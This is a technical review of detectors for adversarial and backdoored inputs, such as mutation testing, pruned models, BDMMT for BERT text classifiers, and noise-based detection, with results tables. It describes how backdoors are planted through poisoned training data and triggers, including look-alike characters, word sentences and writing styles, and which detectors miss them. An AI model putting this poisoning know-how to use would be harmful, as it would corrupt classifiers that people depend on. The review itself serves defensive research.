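| Adversarial inputs flagged | 74.74% | 93.61% | 44.79% | 94.46% |
| Models used per input | 51.12 | 30.04 | 77.16 | 28.50 |
| High-confidence inputs flagged | 58.70% | 94.30% | 32.55% | 91.70% |

GGT also needs less computation than MMT, because running a pruned model takes only 5.22% as much as running a mutant. Thirty pruned models take about as much computation as 1.6 runs of the original model, compared with 51 runs for MMT on CIFAR10. GGT therefore uses about 33 times less computation on CIFAR10 and 52 times less on SVHN. These figures are averages for adversarial inputs, and clean inputs usually need more models, but even 100 pruned models take only about as much computation as five runs of the original.

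Chen and colleagues give no false positive rate for either method in their text or tables, so the detection rates are hard to compare. The pruned models do relabel some clean images. The least accurate one on CIFAR10 must change the label of at least 8.3% of the images the original gets right (1 − 85.34/93.03).

GGT also does better on AUROC, which needs no threshold. With the shortest paths, GGT beat both mutation operators in 13 of 14 comparisons. The exception was the few-pixel attack on CIFAR10, where GF scored 0.9995 and GGT 0.9935. GGT's lowest scores, 0.939 on CIFAR10 and 0.908 on SVHN, were for clean images that the original model mislabels. Models trained on the same data probably make some of the same mistakes, and when the pruned models repeat the original model's mistake, the label does not change.

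### MMT's lower detection rate

MMT caught 74.74% of adversarial inputs on CIFAR10, well below the 90.6% for NAI and 85.5% for GF that Wang and colleagues had reported. With NAI, however, the LCR ranked inputs about as well as before. Over the five groups that appear in both sets of detection results, NAI's average AUROC was 0.943 in the new test and 0.937 in the original, while GF's average fell from 0.933 to 0.902.

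The two new attacks don't explain the difference either, since NAI's AUROC was 0.998 on one and 0.940 on the other. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the decision rule (the threshold and the limit of 100 mutants). The limit also explains why MMT seems to need fewer mutants here than the original averages of 86 for NAI and 122 for GF, since no input could use more than 100.

Wang and colleagues did not test SVHN, so there is no original figure to compare with the 44.79%. It is very low for a detector whose AUROC averaged 0.924 with NAI, although the average with GF was only 0.766. In the original CIFAR10 test, NAI had a similar AUROC and caught twice the share of adversarial inputs, but it also flagged 26% of clean ones.

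### High-confidence inputs

To test their second objection to mutants, Chen and colleagues selected 500 adversarial inputs that the original model mislabeled with confidence above 0.9. MMT's detection rate fell by 16.04 points on CIFAR10 and 12.24 on SVHN. GGT's rose by 0.69 points on CIFAR10 and fell by 2.76 on SVHN.

They then lowered the limit to 20 models. MMT caught hardly any high-confidence inputs, while GGT still caught 61.50% on CIFAR10 and 61.40% on SVHN. Flagging an input requires at least 15 label changes, so most of the high-confidence inputs must have changed label in at least three-quarters of the pruned models. This is the best evidence that the boundaries of pruned models differ from the original's in places where those of mutants do not.

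However, the 500 inputs came from ordinary attacks, none of them designed to produce high confidence. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so it probably contributed few of these inputs. Part of MMT's decline may therefore reflect a different mix of attacks. An attacker who knew about the detector could also aim for high confidence.

Inputs that fool many models at once could be a bigger problem for GGT, because they may keep their wrong label in the pruned copies. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) reports that adversarial inputs made on ResNet50 were about as effective against pruned versions of other networks as against the unpruned versions.

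That test did not check whether each pruned model gave the same wrong label as its original, so it doesn't show that GGT would fail. But Chen and colleagues did not test the substitute-model attack, which had produced some of the CIFAR10 inputs that were hardest for MMT to detect.

### Removing whole channels

Pruned models can also work as detectors without a relational graph. *Adversarial Sample Detection via Channel Pruning*, a 2021 workshop paper, describes a method, tested on CIFAR10 and SVHN, that removes entire channels and flags inputs on which the pruned models tend to disagree with the original. The same research group developed detection by pruned models further in *You Can't Fool All the Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021).

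GGT keeps all the channels and removes connections between them, whereas channel pruning makes the layers smaller. If two successive layers each lose half their channels, only a quarter of the connections between them remain. Ordinary hardware can usually take advantage of smaller layers more easily than of scattered gaps in a full-sized layer.

*Generated Images Are Easier to Forget* (2026) uses pruning to detect AI-generated images rather than adversarial ones. It removes every weight below a certain size, then compares the internal features that the original and pruned models compute for an image. These features tend to differ more for generated images. The comparison gives a graded score instead of only showing whether the label changed.

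### How much of the weakness lay in the mutants

AUROC allows a rough estimate of how much GGT gains from better models and how much from the decision rule. If the scores of clean and adversarial inputs followed bell curves of equal width, a balanced threshold would catch a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2) of adversarial inputs and pass the same share of clean ones, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table gives this share for the average AUROC over the seven groups.

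| Models | CIFAR10: AUROC | CIFAR10: share caught | SVHN: AUROC | SVHN: share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GF mutants | 0.911 | 83% | 0.766 | 70% |
| NAI mutants | 0.950 | 88% | 0.924 | 84% |
| Pruned models, shortest paths | 0.977 | 92% | 0.978 | 92% |

With balanced thresholds, replacing NAI mutants with pruned models would raise detection by about 4 points on CIFAR10 and 8 on SVHN. Replacing GF mutants would raise it by about 9 and 23 points. The reported gains were 19 and 50 points. By this estimate, better models account for less than half of the improvement, even compared with GF, and the rest comes from how the threshold and the 100-model limit affected each method. Real LCRs do not follow bell curves, so the exact split is uncertain.

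If nearly every mutant keeps the label of a high-confidence adversarial input, no threshold can separate that input from clean ones. Only different models or a more detailed measurement of the mutants' outputs could help.

GGT still reduces each input to a single rate, and its threshold has the same weaknesses as MMT's.

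## Training a detector on prediction-change vectors

The trained detector that replaced the threshold came from work on backdoor inputs. Mutating the model changes the labels of adversarial inputs unusually often but those of backdoor inputs unusually rarely, so a backdoor detector has to look for unusually stable labels.

### Why backdoor inputs keep their label

An attacker computes an adversarial change for one particular input and can stop as soon as the label flips. A backdoor trigger is usually the same for every input, so it has to move all of them into the attacker's class, including those that start far from the decision boundary. Most of them therefore end up well past the boundary. Jin and colleagues give this as the reason backdoor inputs change label less often than clean ones when the model is mutated.

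Wei and colleagues' explanation is that, during training, a few neurons learn to respond to the trigger, and these are enough to produce the attacker's class with high probability. The label of a clean input depends on many more neurons, so random mutations are more likely to change it.

The pattern also appears when the changes to the model are not random. *IBD-PSC* (2024) scales up the parameters of batch normalisation layers, which adjust the size of the signals inside a network. The model's confidence stayed more consistent for backdoor images than for clean ones, and a detector based on this worked against 13 attacks.

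The table illustrates what this means for a detector, using the earlier simple model of the label change rate (LCR), LCR = Φ(−m/s), where m is the input's margin and s is the typical shift that a mutation causes. The margins are invented.

| Input | Margin | LCR with gentle mutations (s = 1) | LCR with strong mutations (s = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.25 | 40% | 48% |
| Clean | 2 | 2.3% | 31% |
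| Backdoor | 6 | 0% | 6.7% |

With gentle mutations, only the adversarial input stands out, and the backdoor input looks like a clean input with a very stable label. The backdoor input stands out under strong mutations because it is the only one that rarely changes label.

### Two mutation rates and swapped hypotheses

Jin and colleagues therefore check each input in two stages. The first is ordinary model mutation testing (MMT) with gentle mutants, which flags adversarial inputs. Inputs that pass go on to a set of strong mutants, where the hypotheses are reversed:

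H₀: LCR(x) > t, so x is clean

H₁: LCR(x) ≤ t, so x is a backdoor input

A defender who trusts the model can skip the second stage, and one who worries only about backdoors can skip the first.

Each stage has 100 mutants. That was too few for MMT on MNIST, where an input needed 320 unchanged labels in a row to pass, but an unchanged label is much better evidence when the mutants are strong. If the threshold is 30%, with an indifference region from 27% to 33% and error limits of 5%, each unchanged label moves the running total by ln(0.73/0.67) = 0.086, compared with 0.009 in the MNIST example. A backdoor input whose label never changes would then be caught after 35 mutants.

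Jin and colleagues make the mutants by adding Gaussian noise to the fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. The variance of the noise is the layer's largest weight multiplied by a factor. They chose the factors by experiment, using 0.2 to 0.35 for the gentle mutants, depending on the model, and 0.65 for the strong ones. If the factor for the strong mutants is too large, backdoor inputs change label too and the detector misses them. If it is too small, clean inputs keep their label and cause false alarms.

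They tested the method on four models with backdoors. For MNIST, they added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to 6,000 of the 60,000 training images and made "1" the target class. The resulting model classified every test image with the square as "1" and was still 99.11% accurate on clean images. The other three models recognised either traffic signs, with a white square as the trigger, or the faces of 83 celebrities, with a coloured square or a watermark as the trigger.

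The table gives AUROCs. The last column shows the best of three other detectors, which examine the network's internal features instead of mutating it.

| Data and trigger | Mutation, Carlini-Wagner inputs | Mutation, backdoor inputs | Best other detector, backdoor inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white square | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.9999 |
| Traffic signs, white square | 0.939 | 0.818 | 0.993 |
| Faces, watermark | 0.849 | 0.808 | 0.957 |
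| Faces, coloured square | 0.925 | 0.965 | 0.996 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that adversarial detectors, once adapted, catch backdoor inputs more accurately than adversarial ones. The mutation detector, however, was more accurate on adversarial inputs in three of the four rows. They explain that some backdoor inputs also lie fairly close to the boundary and, like clean inputs, change label under strong mutation. The mutation detector was also the slowest of the four, taking 0.23 seconds per MNIST image and about 0.43 per face.

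The journal version, *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*, appeared in 2023 with three more attacks. One is adversarial but uses a single change for all images. The other two are backdoor attacks, one with a different trigger for each image and one that hides the trigger in the training data. The AUROCs for mutation were:

| Data | Universal adversarial change | Backdoor, trigger varies by image | Backdoor, hidden trigger |
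|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.989 | 0.957 | 0.990 |
| Traffic signs | 0.781 | 0.882 | 0.885 |
| Faces | 0.868 | 0.658 | 0.828 |

These results only partly support the explanation based on distance. A universal adversarial change has to work on many images, so it should push them further past the boundary and make them harder to detect than Carlini-Wagner inputs. They were harder to detect on traffic signs but not on MNIST. A trigger tailored to each image doesn't need to push as far, so it should be harder to detect than a fixed one. This was true on faces, but on MNIST and traffic signs the tailored trigger was easier to detect than the white square. The hidden-trigger result for faces means little because that model labelled only 35.63% of clean images correctly, which few users would accept.

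### The prediction-change vector

Jin and colleagues' method requires strong mutations because the LCR counts only label flips. Effects too weak to flip a label still show up in the model's probabilities.

Wei and colleagues' method, BDMMT, uses these smaller changes. For an input x, a model m and a mutant m′, the prediction change is

pc(x, m, m′) = |prob(x, m) − prob(x, m′)|

and the prediction-change vector lists it for all N mutants:

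PCV(x, m) = (pc(x, m, m′₁), …, pc(x, m, m′_N))

Wei and colleagues define prob only as the model's "prediction probability", which most naturally means the probability of the class that the original model chose. If it meant each model's highest probability, the change would be zero when the original model gave one class 90% and a mutant gave a different class 90%.

In an example with two inputs, a two-class model and five mutants, a mutant changes an input's label only if it gives the original class a probability below 0.5.

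| | Original | Mutant 1 | Mutant 2 | Mutant 3 | Mutant 4 | Mutant 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A, probability | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Input A, change | – | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Input B, probability | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Input B, change | – | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

No mutated copy changes the label of either input, so both have an LCR of zero and no threshold on the LCR can separate them. But the changes in their vectors add up to 1.19 for input A and 0.02 for input B. In BDMMT's setting, A looks like a clean input and B like a backdoor input, although B could also be a clean input that is easy to classify.

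Some of this difference comes from the way networks compute probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the predicted class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is its score minus the other class's score. This curve flattens near 1, so if a mutation lowers d by 1, a probability of 0.90 falls to 0.77, but one of 0.99 falls only to 0.97. A very confident prediction therefore has small entries in its vector even if the mutants change d as much as they do for other inputs.

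That only partly explains input B. The mutants lowered A's score difference by 1.15 to 1.87. The same shifts would have brought B down to between 0.97 and 0.94, but it stayed at 0.98 or above. Still, on real data, the original model's confidence may already provide some of the information in the vector, and it takes no extra computation to measure. Wei and colleagues did not test how well confidence alone would separate backdoor inputs from clean ones.

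The vector also leaves out information that the LCR includes. It records the absolute size of each change, but not its direction or the original probability. If the original probability is 0.60 and the change is 0.20, the mutant's probability could be 0.80, which keeps the label, or 0.40, which flips it. A detector given signed changes and the original probability could recover both the LCR and the sizes of the changes, at least with two classes.

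### Planting a second backdoor

Training a classifier on prediction-change vectors requires labelled examples of both clean and malicious inputs. A defender could produce adversarial inputs by attacking their own model. Backdoor inputs are harder to obtain because only the attacker knows the trigger.

Wei and colleagues consider a user who downloads a language model from a third party. The user can't see the training data and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor, but does have clean texts for the task. Wei and colleagues also assume that the user knows which class an attacker would target. For example, an attacker would want a filter that blocks hateful posts to classify them as harmless. If the target is unknown, the user can repeat the procedure for each class.

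The defender creates the missing examples by planting their own backdoor. They choose a trigger, add it to some of the clean texts, relabel these with the target class, and retrain the suspect model on a mixture of clean and altered texts. The model now has this backdoor in addition to any it already had, and the defender can make as many correctly labelled backdoor inputs as they need.

This works only if the attacker's backdoor inputs resemble the defender's. Wei and colleagues assume that similar triggers produce similar backdoors, citing earlier work in which defenders reconstructed approximate triggers that were good enough for a defence. They don't assume this holds across different kinds of trigger, so they retrain the model three times, once each with a trigger made from characters, words and whole sentences. One of the three should match the attacker's type. The table gives the triggers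 for IMDB, a set of film reviews.

| Type | Attacker's trigger | Defender's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Look-alike symbols for five characters at the start | Look-alike symbols for three characters in the middle |
| Word | A sentence containing "movie", "dinner" and "computer" | A sentence containing "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" |
| Sentence | Text from a small language model, beam width 50, maximum length 1,500 | Text from the same kind of model, beam width 30, maximum length 1,000 |

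(The beam width is the number of candidate continuations that the text generator keeps at each step.)

The two triggers in each row differ in detail but are built the same way. At the character level, the model receives almost the same input from both. BERT, the language model in these experiments, splits text into pieces from its vocabulary and replaces look-alike symbols with a marker for unknown text, so both triggers insert the same marker, only in different places and numbers. This probably helps explain why the detector caught every character-level backdoor input in the main tests. The experiments do not show how well the detector would work on a trigger unlike all three of the defender's.

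Wei and colleagues also tried triggers based on writing style. An attacker rewrites a text in the style of the Bible, song lyrics, Shakespeare or tweets, and the model learns to associate the style with the target class. For these attacks, the defender retrains the model only once, with poetry as the trigger.

The defender needs a lot of data. On IMDB, Wei and colleagues set aside 7,500 of the 25,000 training reviews for retraining, and used another 25,000 reviews to test the retrained models and to build and test the detector. They regard both sets as text that a defender could collect while using the model. The reviews must have correct labels, which users of a deployed system rarely supply.

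### From 300 mutants to one decision

The defender makes 100 mutants of each retrained model. Wei and colleagues compared five mutation operators at rates of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. Four are the operators that Wang and colleagues used for MMT. The fifth, *neuron effect block* (NEB), stops a neuron from influencing later layers by setting all its outgoing weights to zero.

Wei and colleagues chose a different mutation operator for each type of trigger: neuron switch (NS) at a rate of 0.03 for characters, neuron activation inverse (NAI) at 0.05 for words, and NEB at 0.05 for sentences. The choice matters most for words, where NAI at that rate caught 96% of backdoor inputs in a preliminary test and Gaussian fuzzing caught 26%. They made these choices on IMDB and kept them for Yelp reviews and AG news articles.

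Wei and colleagues used a version of BERT with 12 layers and about 83,000 neurons available for mutation. A mutation rate of 0.03 therefore changes about 2,500 neurons, and a rate of 0.05 changes about 4,150. The mutations don't change the part that turns words into numbers or the part that produces the final label. Wei and colleagues mention no accuracy filter like the one in MMT, so some mutants may be much less accurate than the original model.

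Wei and colleagues settled on 100 mutants as a compromise between storage and detection. In the first version of their paper, they attribute this choice to experience and observation, while the abstract of the 2024 journal version lists the number of mutants among the settings they selected by experiment.

To build the training set, the defender keeps only the backdoor inputs that fool the retrained model and the clean inputs that it labels correctly. Each input becomes a vector of 100 prediction changes between the retrained model and its mutants. Leaving out mislabelled clean inputs inflated MMT's results, but it probably matters less here. Those inputs tend to lie near the decision boundary and their predictions change a lot, which should lead this detector to classify them as clean. Its false alarms are more likely to come from clean inputs that the model labels very confidently.

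The detector is a small neural network with three fully connected layers. ReLU follows each of the first two layers, and a sigmoid follows the third to produce a score between 0 and 1. A single detector learns from the vectors of all three retrained models.

When a new text arrives, the system runs it through the three retrained models and their 300 mutants, which gives three vectors. The detector checks each vector separately and flags the text if any of them looks like a backdoor input. Texts that aren't flagged go to the original model, which produces the label the user sees.

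The rule suits a defender who doesn't know the attacker's type of trigger, since one matching retrained model is enough to catch it. But it gives every clean text three chances to cause a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged 2% of clean texts, the combined rate would be between 2% and 6%, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. If the mistakes were independent, it would be 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%.

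Unlike the sequential test in MMT, this procedure can't stop early when the evidence is clear, because the network needs all 100 entries as input. However, all the retraining and mutation happens before deployment, so checking each text only requires running the 303 models and the small detector.

Wei and colleagues trained and tested the detector only on backdoor inputs, so their results don't measure its accuracy on adversarial ones. The detector flags inputs with small prediction changes. An adversarial input near the decision boundary would produce large changes, so the detector would probably classify it as clean. Catching adversarial inputs would require a separate detector trained on their prediction-change vectors, or at least a third class in the existing one.

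### When it matters which mutant changed

Unlike the LCR, a vector records which mutant produced each change. This is useful only if the detector uses the same mutants for every input.

Suppose that it draws new random mutants each time and records only whether each one changes the label. If the input's LCR is q and z of the n mutants change the label, the probability of that exact sequence of results is

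qᶻ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᶻ

The formula contains the number of changes but not their order. If two of five mutants change the label, the ten possible sequences are equally likely whether q is 5% or 50%, so knowing which one occurred adds no information about q. In statistical terms, the count z is sufficient for q. This is why the sequential tests of Wang and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues need only z and n. A neural network given the whole list of changes could not learn more about the LCR than z and n already provide.

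When new mutants are generated for each input, the sizes of the changes can still help, as inputs A and B show. The order of the changes isn't useful, because the third mutant for one input doesn't correspond to the third mutant for the next. A detector could therefore sort the changes from smallest to largest, or keep only summaries such as their average and spread.

With a fixed set of mutants, the position in the list carries information, because some mutants separate adversarial from clean inputs better than others. Suppose two stored mutants behave as follows on each kind of input.

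| | Clean inputs relabelled | Adversarial inputs relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Mutant 1 | 2% | 60% |
| Mutant 2 | 20% | 25% |

If only mutant 1 changes an input's label, the LCR is 50%. If only mutant 2 does, the LCR is also 50%. But the two results point in opposite directions. Assuming that the mutants err independently within each group, the first result is 28 times as likely for an adversarial input as for a clean one:

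(0.60 × 0.75) / (0.02 × 0.80) = 28.1

The second is only about half as likely for an adversarial input as for a clean one:

(0.40 × 0.25) / (0.98 × 0.20) = 0.51

A trained detector can learn to give mutant 1 more weight than mutant 2, whereas the LCR weights them equally. Real mutants can also differ greatly, as Kim and colleagues found with their two NAI mutants of the same model.

However, the detector works only with the mutants it was trained on. If an engineer replaced the two mutants, or just stored them in the opposite order, the detector would apply the weight it had learned for mutant 1 to a much less informative mutant. Adapting the detector to new mutants takes more work than recalculating a threshold, because it has to be retrained on new vectors from both clean and malicious inputs. For BDMMT, any update to the language model would mean planting three new backdoors, making 300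 new mutants and retraining the detector.

BDMMT stores its mutants, so it could in principle learn which ones are informative, but training a single detector on all three sets makes this harder. The 17th entry in a vector may come from an NS mutant of one retrained model, an NAI mutant of another or an NEB mutant of the third, and the network applies the same weights in every case. It may partly distinguish the sets by the overall pattern of a vector, but it probably learns more about the sizes of the changes than about which mutants produced them. The detector for writing styles avoids this problem because it uses only one set.

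Researchers could test how much the detector's accuracy depends on which mutant produced each change by shuffling the entries of every vector into a different random order and training the detector again. If the accuracy stayed the same, only the sizes of the changes would matter, and a detector based on a few summary statistics might do just as well. Wei and colleagues report neither this experiment nor one with a separate detector for each set of mutants.

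## What the trained detector changes in performance

In tests by Wei and colleagues, BDMMT flagged 89% to 100% of backdoor inputs with character, word or sentence triggers, along with 1.8% to 17.7% of clean texts. None of these tests included adversarial inputs. The evidence on trained detectors for adversarial inputs comes from methods that don't use mutants.

### Backdoor inputs on IMDB, Yelp and AG News

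The tests compared BDMMT with three earlier detectors. STRIP makes altered copies of a text and measures how much the predicted class varies among them, because a trigger tends to keep the class fixed. ONION removes words one at a time and looks for one whose removal makes the text much more natural, as scored by a language model. RAP inserts a rare word, tuned to lower the model's confidence in clean texts by a set amount, and checks whether the confidence falls as expected.

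In each cell, the first number is the percentage of backdoor inputs flagged and the second is the percentage of clean texts flagged.

| Data and trigger | BDMMT | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, characters | 100 / 2.8 | 87.3 / 5.1 | 78.8 / 10.9 | 0 / 5.4 |
| IMDB, words | 89.4 / 4.3 | 6.2 / 5.0 | 95.5 / 18.9 | 5.6 / 5.6 |
| IMDB, sentences | 96.6 / 1.8 | 14.3 / 5.0 | 59.5 / 56.6 | 3.3 / 5.4 |
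| Yelp, characters | 100 / 2.1 | 31.9 / 5.1 | 84.7 / 29.3 | 0.1 / 5.0 |
| Yelp, words | 93.4 / 4.6 | 5.1 / 5.1 | 84.9 / 38.0 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Yelp, sentences | 98.0 / 3.7 | 2.5 / 5.1 | 84.2 / 84.5 | 3.3 / 5.0 |
| AG News, characters | 100 / 17.7 | 91.2 / 5.1 | 81.5 / 67.8 | 99.9 / 5.0 |
| AG News, words | 92.0 / 9.7 | 5.1 / 5.1 | 75.8 / 37.7 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| AG News, sentences | 100 / 6.5 | 6.3 / 5.1 | 90.7 / 87.8 | 5.0 / 5.0 |

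BDMMT has the best balance between detection rate and false alarm rate in eight of the nine rows. The exception is character triggers on AG News, where RAP caught almost as many backdoor inputs with less than a third of the false alarms. ONION caught more inputs with word triggers on IMDB than BDMMT did, but with over four times as many false alarms.

The other detectors did badly partly because Wei and colleagues chose triggers that read naturally and that, to their knowledge, no existing defence could stop. The results therefore show that BDMMT works where other detectors fail, but provide little evidence of how it compares on older, cruder triggers.

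Some of the baseline figures also look odd. In six cases, STRIP or RAP flagged the same percentage of backdoor and clean texts to two decimal places, which is unlikely for two separate groups. RAP also caught 99.9% of character triggers on AG News but none of the same kind on IMDB. The baselines may have been run or scored incorrectly.

BDMMT's three highest false positive rates are all on AG News. Wei and colleagues suggest that replacing a fixed number of characters affects short news items more than long reviews. But clean texts contain no replaced characters, so this could cause false alarms only indirectly, through what the retrained models or the detector learned. Text length may also not be the cause, because AG News has four classes and the other two datasets have two each.

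Even the lower false-alarm rates would be a problem if attacks were rare. If 1 text in 1,000 carried a trigger, about 5% of alarms would be real in BDMMT's best case (sentence triggers on IMDB) and 0.6% in its worst (character triggers on AG News).

### Triggers based on writing style

BDMMT did less well when the trigger was a writing style. The table gives the same two percentages for four styles on film reviews (SST-2), posts labelled as hateful or harmless (Hate-Speech), and news.

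| Attacker's style | SST-2 | Hate-Speech | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 92.1 / 5.4 | 78.8 / 3.7 | 92.9 / 1.9 |
| Song lyrics | 69.6 / 6.3 | 48.4 / 5.7 | 94.4 / 1.6 |
| Shakespeare | 82.6 / 5.5 | 53.3 / 3.9 | 76.3 / 1.6 |
| Tweets | 84.8 / 4.6 | 21.1 / 4.7 | 89.9 / 1.7 |

BDMMT still improves on the other detectors, which performed close to chance on all of these attacks. But it missed nearly four in five tweet-style inputs on Hate-Speech. Wei and colleagues leave this dataset out when they list their main results, and attribute its poor quality to some meaningless texts. Those texts can't fully explain the misses, because the detector caught 79% of Bible-style inputs in the same dataset. The defender's own trigger was poetry, which may resemble some styles more than others.

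### How much depends on the mutation operator

The choice of mutation operator can affect performance more than what the detector learns does. The table gives the percentage of word-trigger backdoor inputs flagged on IMDB.

| Operator | Rate 0.03 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | 26.6 | 26.4 | 35.9 |
| Neuron effect block | 35.1 | 59.6 | 34.7 |
| Neuron switch | 58.1 | 56.6 | 36.7 |
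| Weight shuffling | 68.9 | 71.1 | 61.5 |
| Neuron activation inverse | 85.4 | 96.0 | 93.2 |

False positive rates were below 4% in every case, so the weaker operators' errors were mostly missed attacks. The effect of the mutation rate is hard to predict. With neuron effect block, the detection rate rose by 25 percentage points between mutation rates of 0.03 and 0.05 and then fell by the same amount.

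The mutation operator that works best for one kind of trigger can be useless for another. For Bible-style triggers on SST-2, NAI flagged 96.3% of backdoor inputs but also 54% of clean texts, and changing the mutation rate hardly affected either figure. Weight shuffling at 0.07 flagged both kinds of input at nearly the same rates as NAI.

These mutants were probably so damaged that they gave every text the same output. The prediction changes would then depend almost entirely on which class the original model had chosen. The original model puts all successful backdoor inputs in the attacker's target class, along with roughly half of the clean texts in a balanced two-class dataset, which would explain both percentages. MMT's accuracy filter would have removed such mutants.

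Wei and colleagues chose their operators using results on simulated attacks, which a real defender could not do for an unknown attack. The IMDB results are therefore somewhat optimistic. The 92.1% for Bible-style triggers on SST-2 comes from a setting they picked after trying 15 on that same attack. Yelp and AG News are a fairer test because the operators were already fixed. Detection of word triggers remained high on these datasets, at 93.4% and 92.0%, but the triggers were of the same kinds as on IMDB.

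The preliminary IMDB tests also assumed that the defender knew the type of trigger. Without that knowledge, BDMMT uses three retrained models and one shared detector. The false positive rate then rose from 0% to 2.8% for character triggers, from 3.7% to 4.3% for word triggers and from 0.7% to 1.8% for sentence triggers. Detection of word triggers fell from 96.0% to 89.4%. Checking three vectors instead of one can only add alarms, so detection probably fell because the shared detector is less sensitive to word triggers than one trained on them alone.

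### An AUC taken from a single cut-off

Wei and colleagues also report an "AUC" for each test. In their main results, it always equals the average of the true positive rate T and one minus the false positive rate F:

AUC = (T + 1 − F) / 2

For word triggers on IMDB, the reported area under the curve is (0.8937 + 0.9575)/2 = 0.926. This formula gives the area under a curve with only one measured point, joined by straight lines to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the figure must have been computed from the detector's final yes-or-no answers, not from its scores.

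This AUC therefore adds nothing to the two rates and does not show how the detector would perform at other thresholds. It also isn't comparable with the AUROCs for MMT, which cover all thresholds. A full curve usually bends above the two straight lines, so BDMMT's true AUROC is probably higher than reported.

### No test against a threshold

None of these results show that the trained network does better than a threshold would. The three other detectors differ from BDMMT both in what they measure and in how they decide, and Wei and colleagues never apply a threshold to their own prediction-change vectors. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they again mention only a comparison with three existing defences.

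BDMMT's only evidence on this point favours the threshold. The paper remarks that a simple threshold on the summed prediction changes can separate 100 clean reviews from 100 backdoor ones. The mutants came from the attacker's model itself, before any second backdoor was planted, so a defender might be able to skip the retraining and flag any text whose total change is unusually small for a clean text. But 100 clean reviews are too few to show whether such a threshold would match BDMMT's false positive rates. Even if it flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

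A fair test would take the vectors that BDMMT already produces and compare the network with a threshold on each vector's sum, at the same false positive rate. The test should also include the original model's confidence. If the network performed clearly better, the pattern across mutants would matter, not just the total.

Wei and colleagues also tested the detector only on clean texts that the model labels correctly, and they don't report how accurate their models are. If a model mislabelled 10% of clean IMDB reviews, the false positive rate for sentence triggers could be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.6%, depending on how many of the mislabelled reviews the detector flagged. The lower end is more likely, because mislabelled texts tend to have large prediction changes. The test data also leave out backdoor inputs that fail to fool the model, but those inputs do no harm.

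### A trained detector for adversarial inputs

Huang, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, trained a detector on adversarial images. It adds random noise to the image, where MMT changes the model, but it uses the size of each change in much the same way as BDMMT. For each noisy copy, it computes the relative drop in the score of the class that the model originally chose:

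r = (F(x) − F(x + η)) / F(x)

Here F is the score of that class, x is the image and η is the noise. If the score falls from 0.80 to 0.60, r is 0.25. If the noise pushes the image back into its correct class and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.05, r is 0.94.

The detector then sorts the drops and keeps 17 quantiles, from the 10th percentile to the 90th in steps of five. Sorting discards the order of the drops, which isn't useful because the noise is new for every image. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, takes the 17 numbers and outputs a confidence that the image is adversarial.

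Huang and colleagues also worked out how much noise the method needs. If an adversarial image is a distance d from a flat decision boundary and the noise has standard deviation σ, the probability that at least one of m noisy copies crosses the boundary is

1 − Φ(d/σ)ᵐ

where Φ has the same meaning as before. For 50 copies and σ = 0.05, this is about 68% at a distance of 0.1 but only 0.2% at 0.2. More noise reaches further, but eventually changes the labels of clean images too.

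The table gives AUROCs for three attacks, including the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps. It compares the noise detector with feature squeezing and SafetyNet, a detector that depends on the particular model it protects.

| Data and attack | Noise detector | Feature squeezing | SafetyNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BIM | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.931 |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.908 |
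| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR10, BIM | 0.928 | 0.897 | 0.814 |
| CIFAR10, DeepFool | 0.984 | 0.898 | 0.814 |
| CIFAR10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.957 | 0.916 | 0.820 |
| ImageNet, BIM | 0.919 | 0.461 | 0.656 |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 0.910 | 0.898 | 0.423 |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 0.869 | 0.827 | 0.685 |

The noise detector was best or tied for best in eight of the nine rows. nMutant, which only counts label changes, scored 0.839 on Carlini-Wagner inputs from CIFAR10, against 0.957 here. The gap fits the idea that the sizes of the changes contain extra information, but the comparison is rough because the models, alterations and attack settings all differed.

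Part of the method's accuracy comes from changing the classifier. Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier on noisy images, so that clean images would keep their labels under noise. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector then caught 98.7% of Carlini-Wagner inputs on CIFAR10, compared with about 77% without the noise training. This training lowered the classifier's normal accuracy by about 1 to 3%.

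### Transfer between attacks

A detector trained on one attack may miss another. Huang and colleagues trained a separate detector on each of seven attacks and tested it on all seven. The table gives the percentage of adversarial inputs that three of these detectors caught on CIFAR10 at a false positive rate of 5%. The "max" versions of FGSM and BIM limit how much any one pixel can change, and the "distance" versions limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

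| Tested on | Trained on FGSM (max) | Trained on FGSM (distance) | Trained on Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (max) | 98 | 72 | 79 |
| FGSM (distance) | 94 | 77 | 79 |
| BIM (max) | 98 | 75 | 80 |
| BIM (distance) | 93 | 77 | 79 |
| JSMA | 100 | 90 | 91 |
| DeepFool | 100 | 86 | 84 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99 | 93 | 99 |

The first detector transfers well to every attack, but the third drops from 99% on the attack it was trained on to about 79% on four others. Training on the expected attack is not always best, because the second detector caught 77% of the inputs it was trained to find, while the first caught 94% of them.

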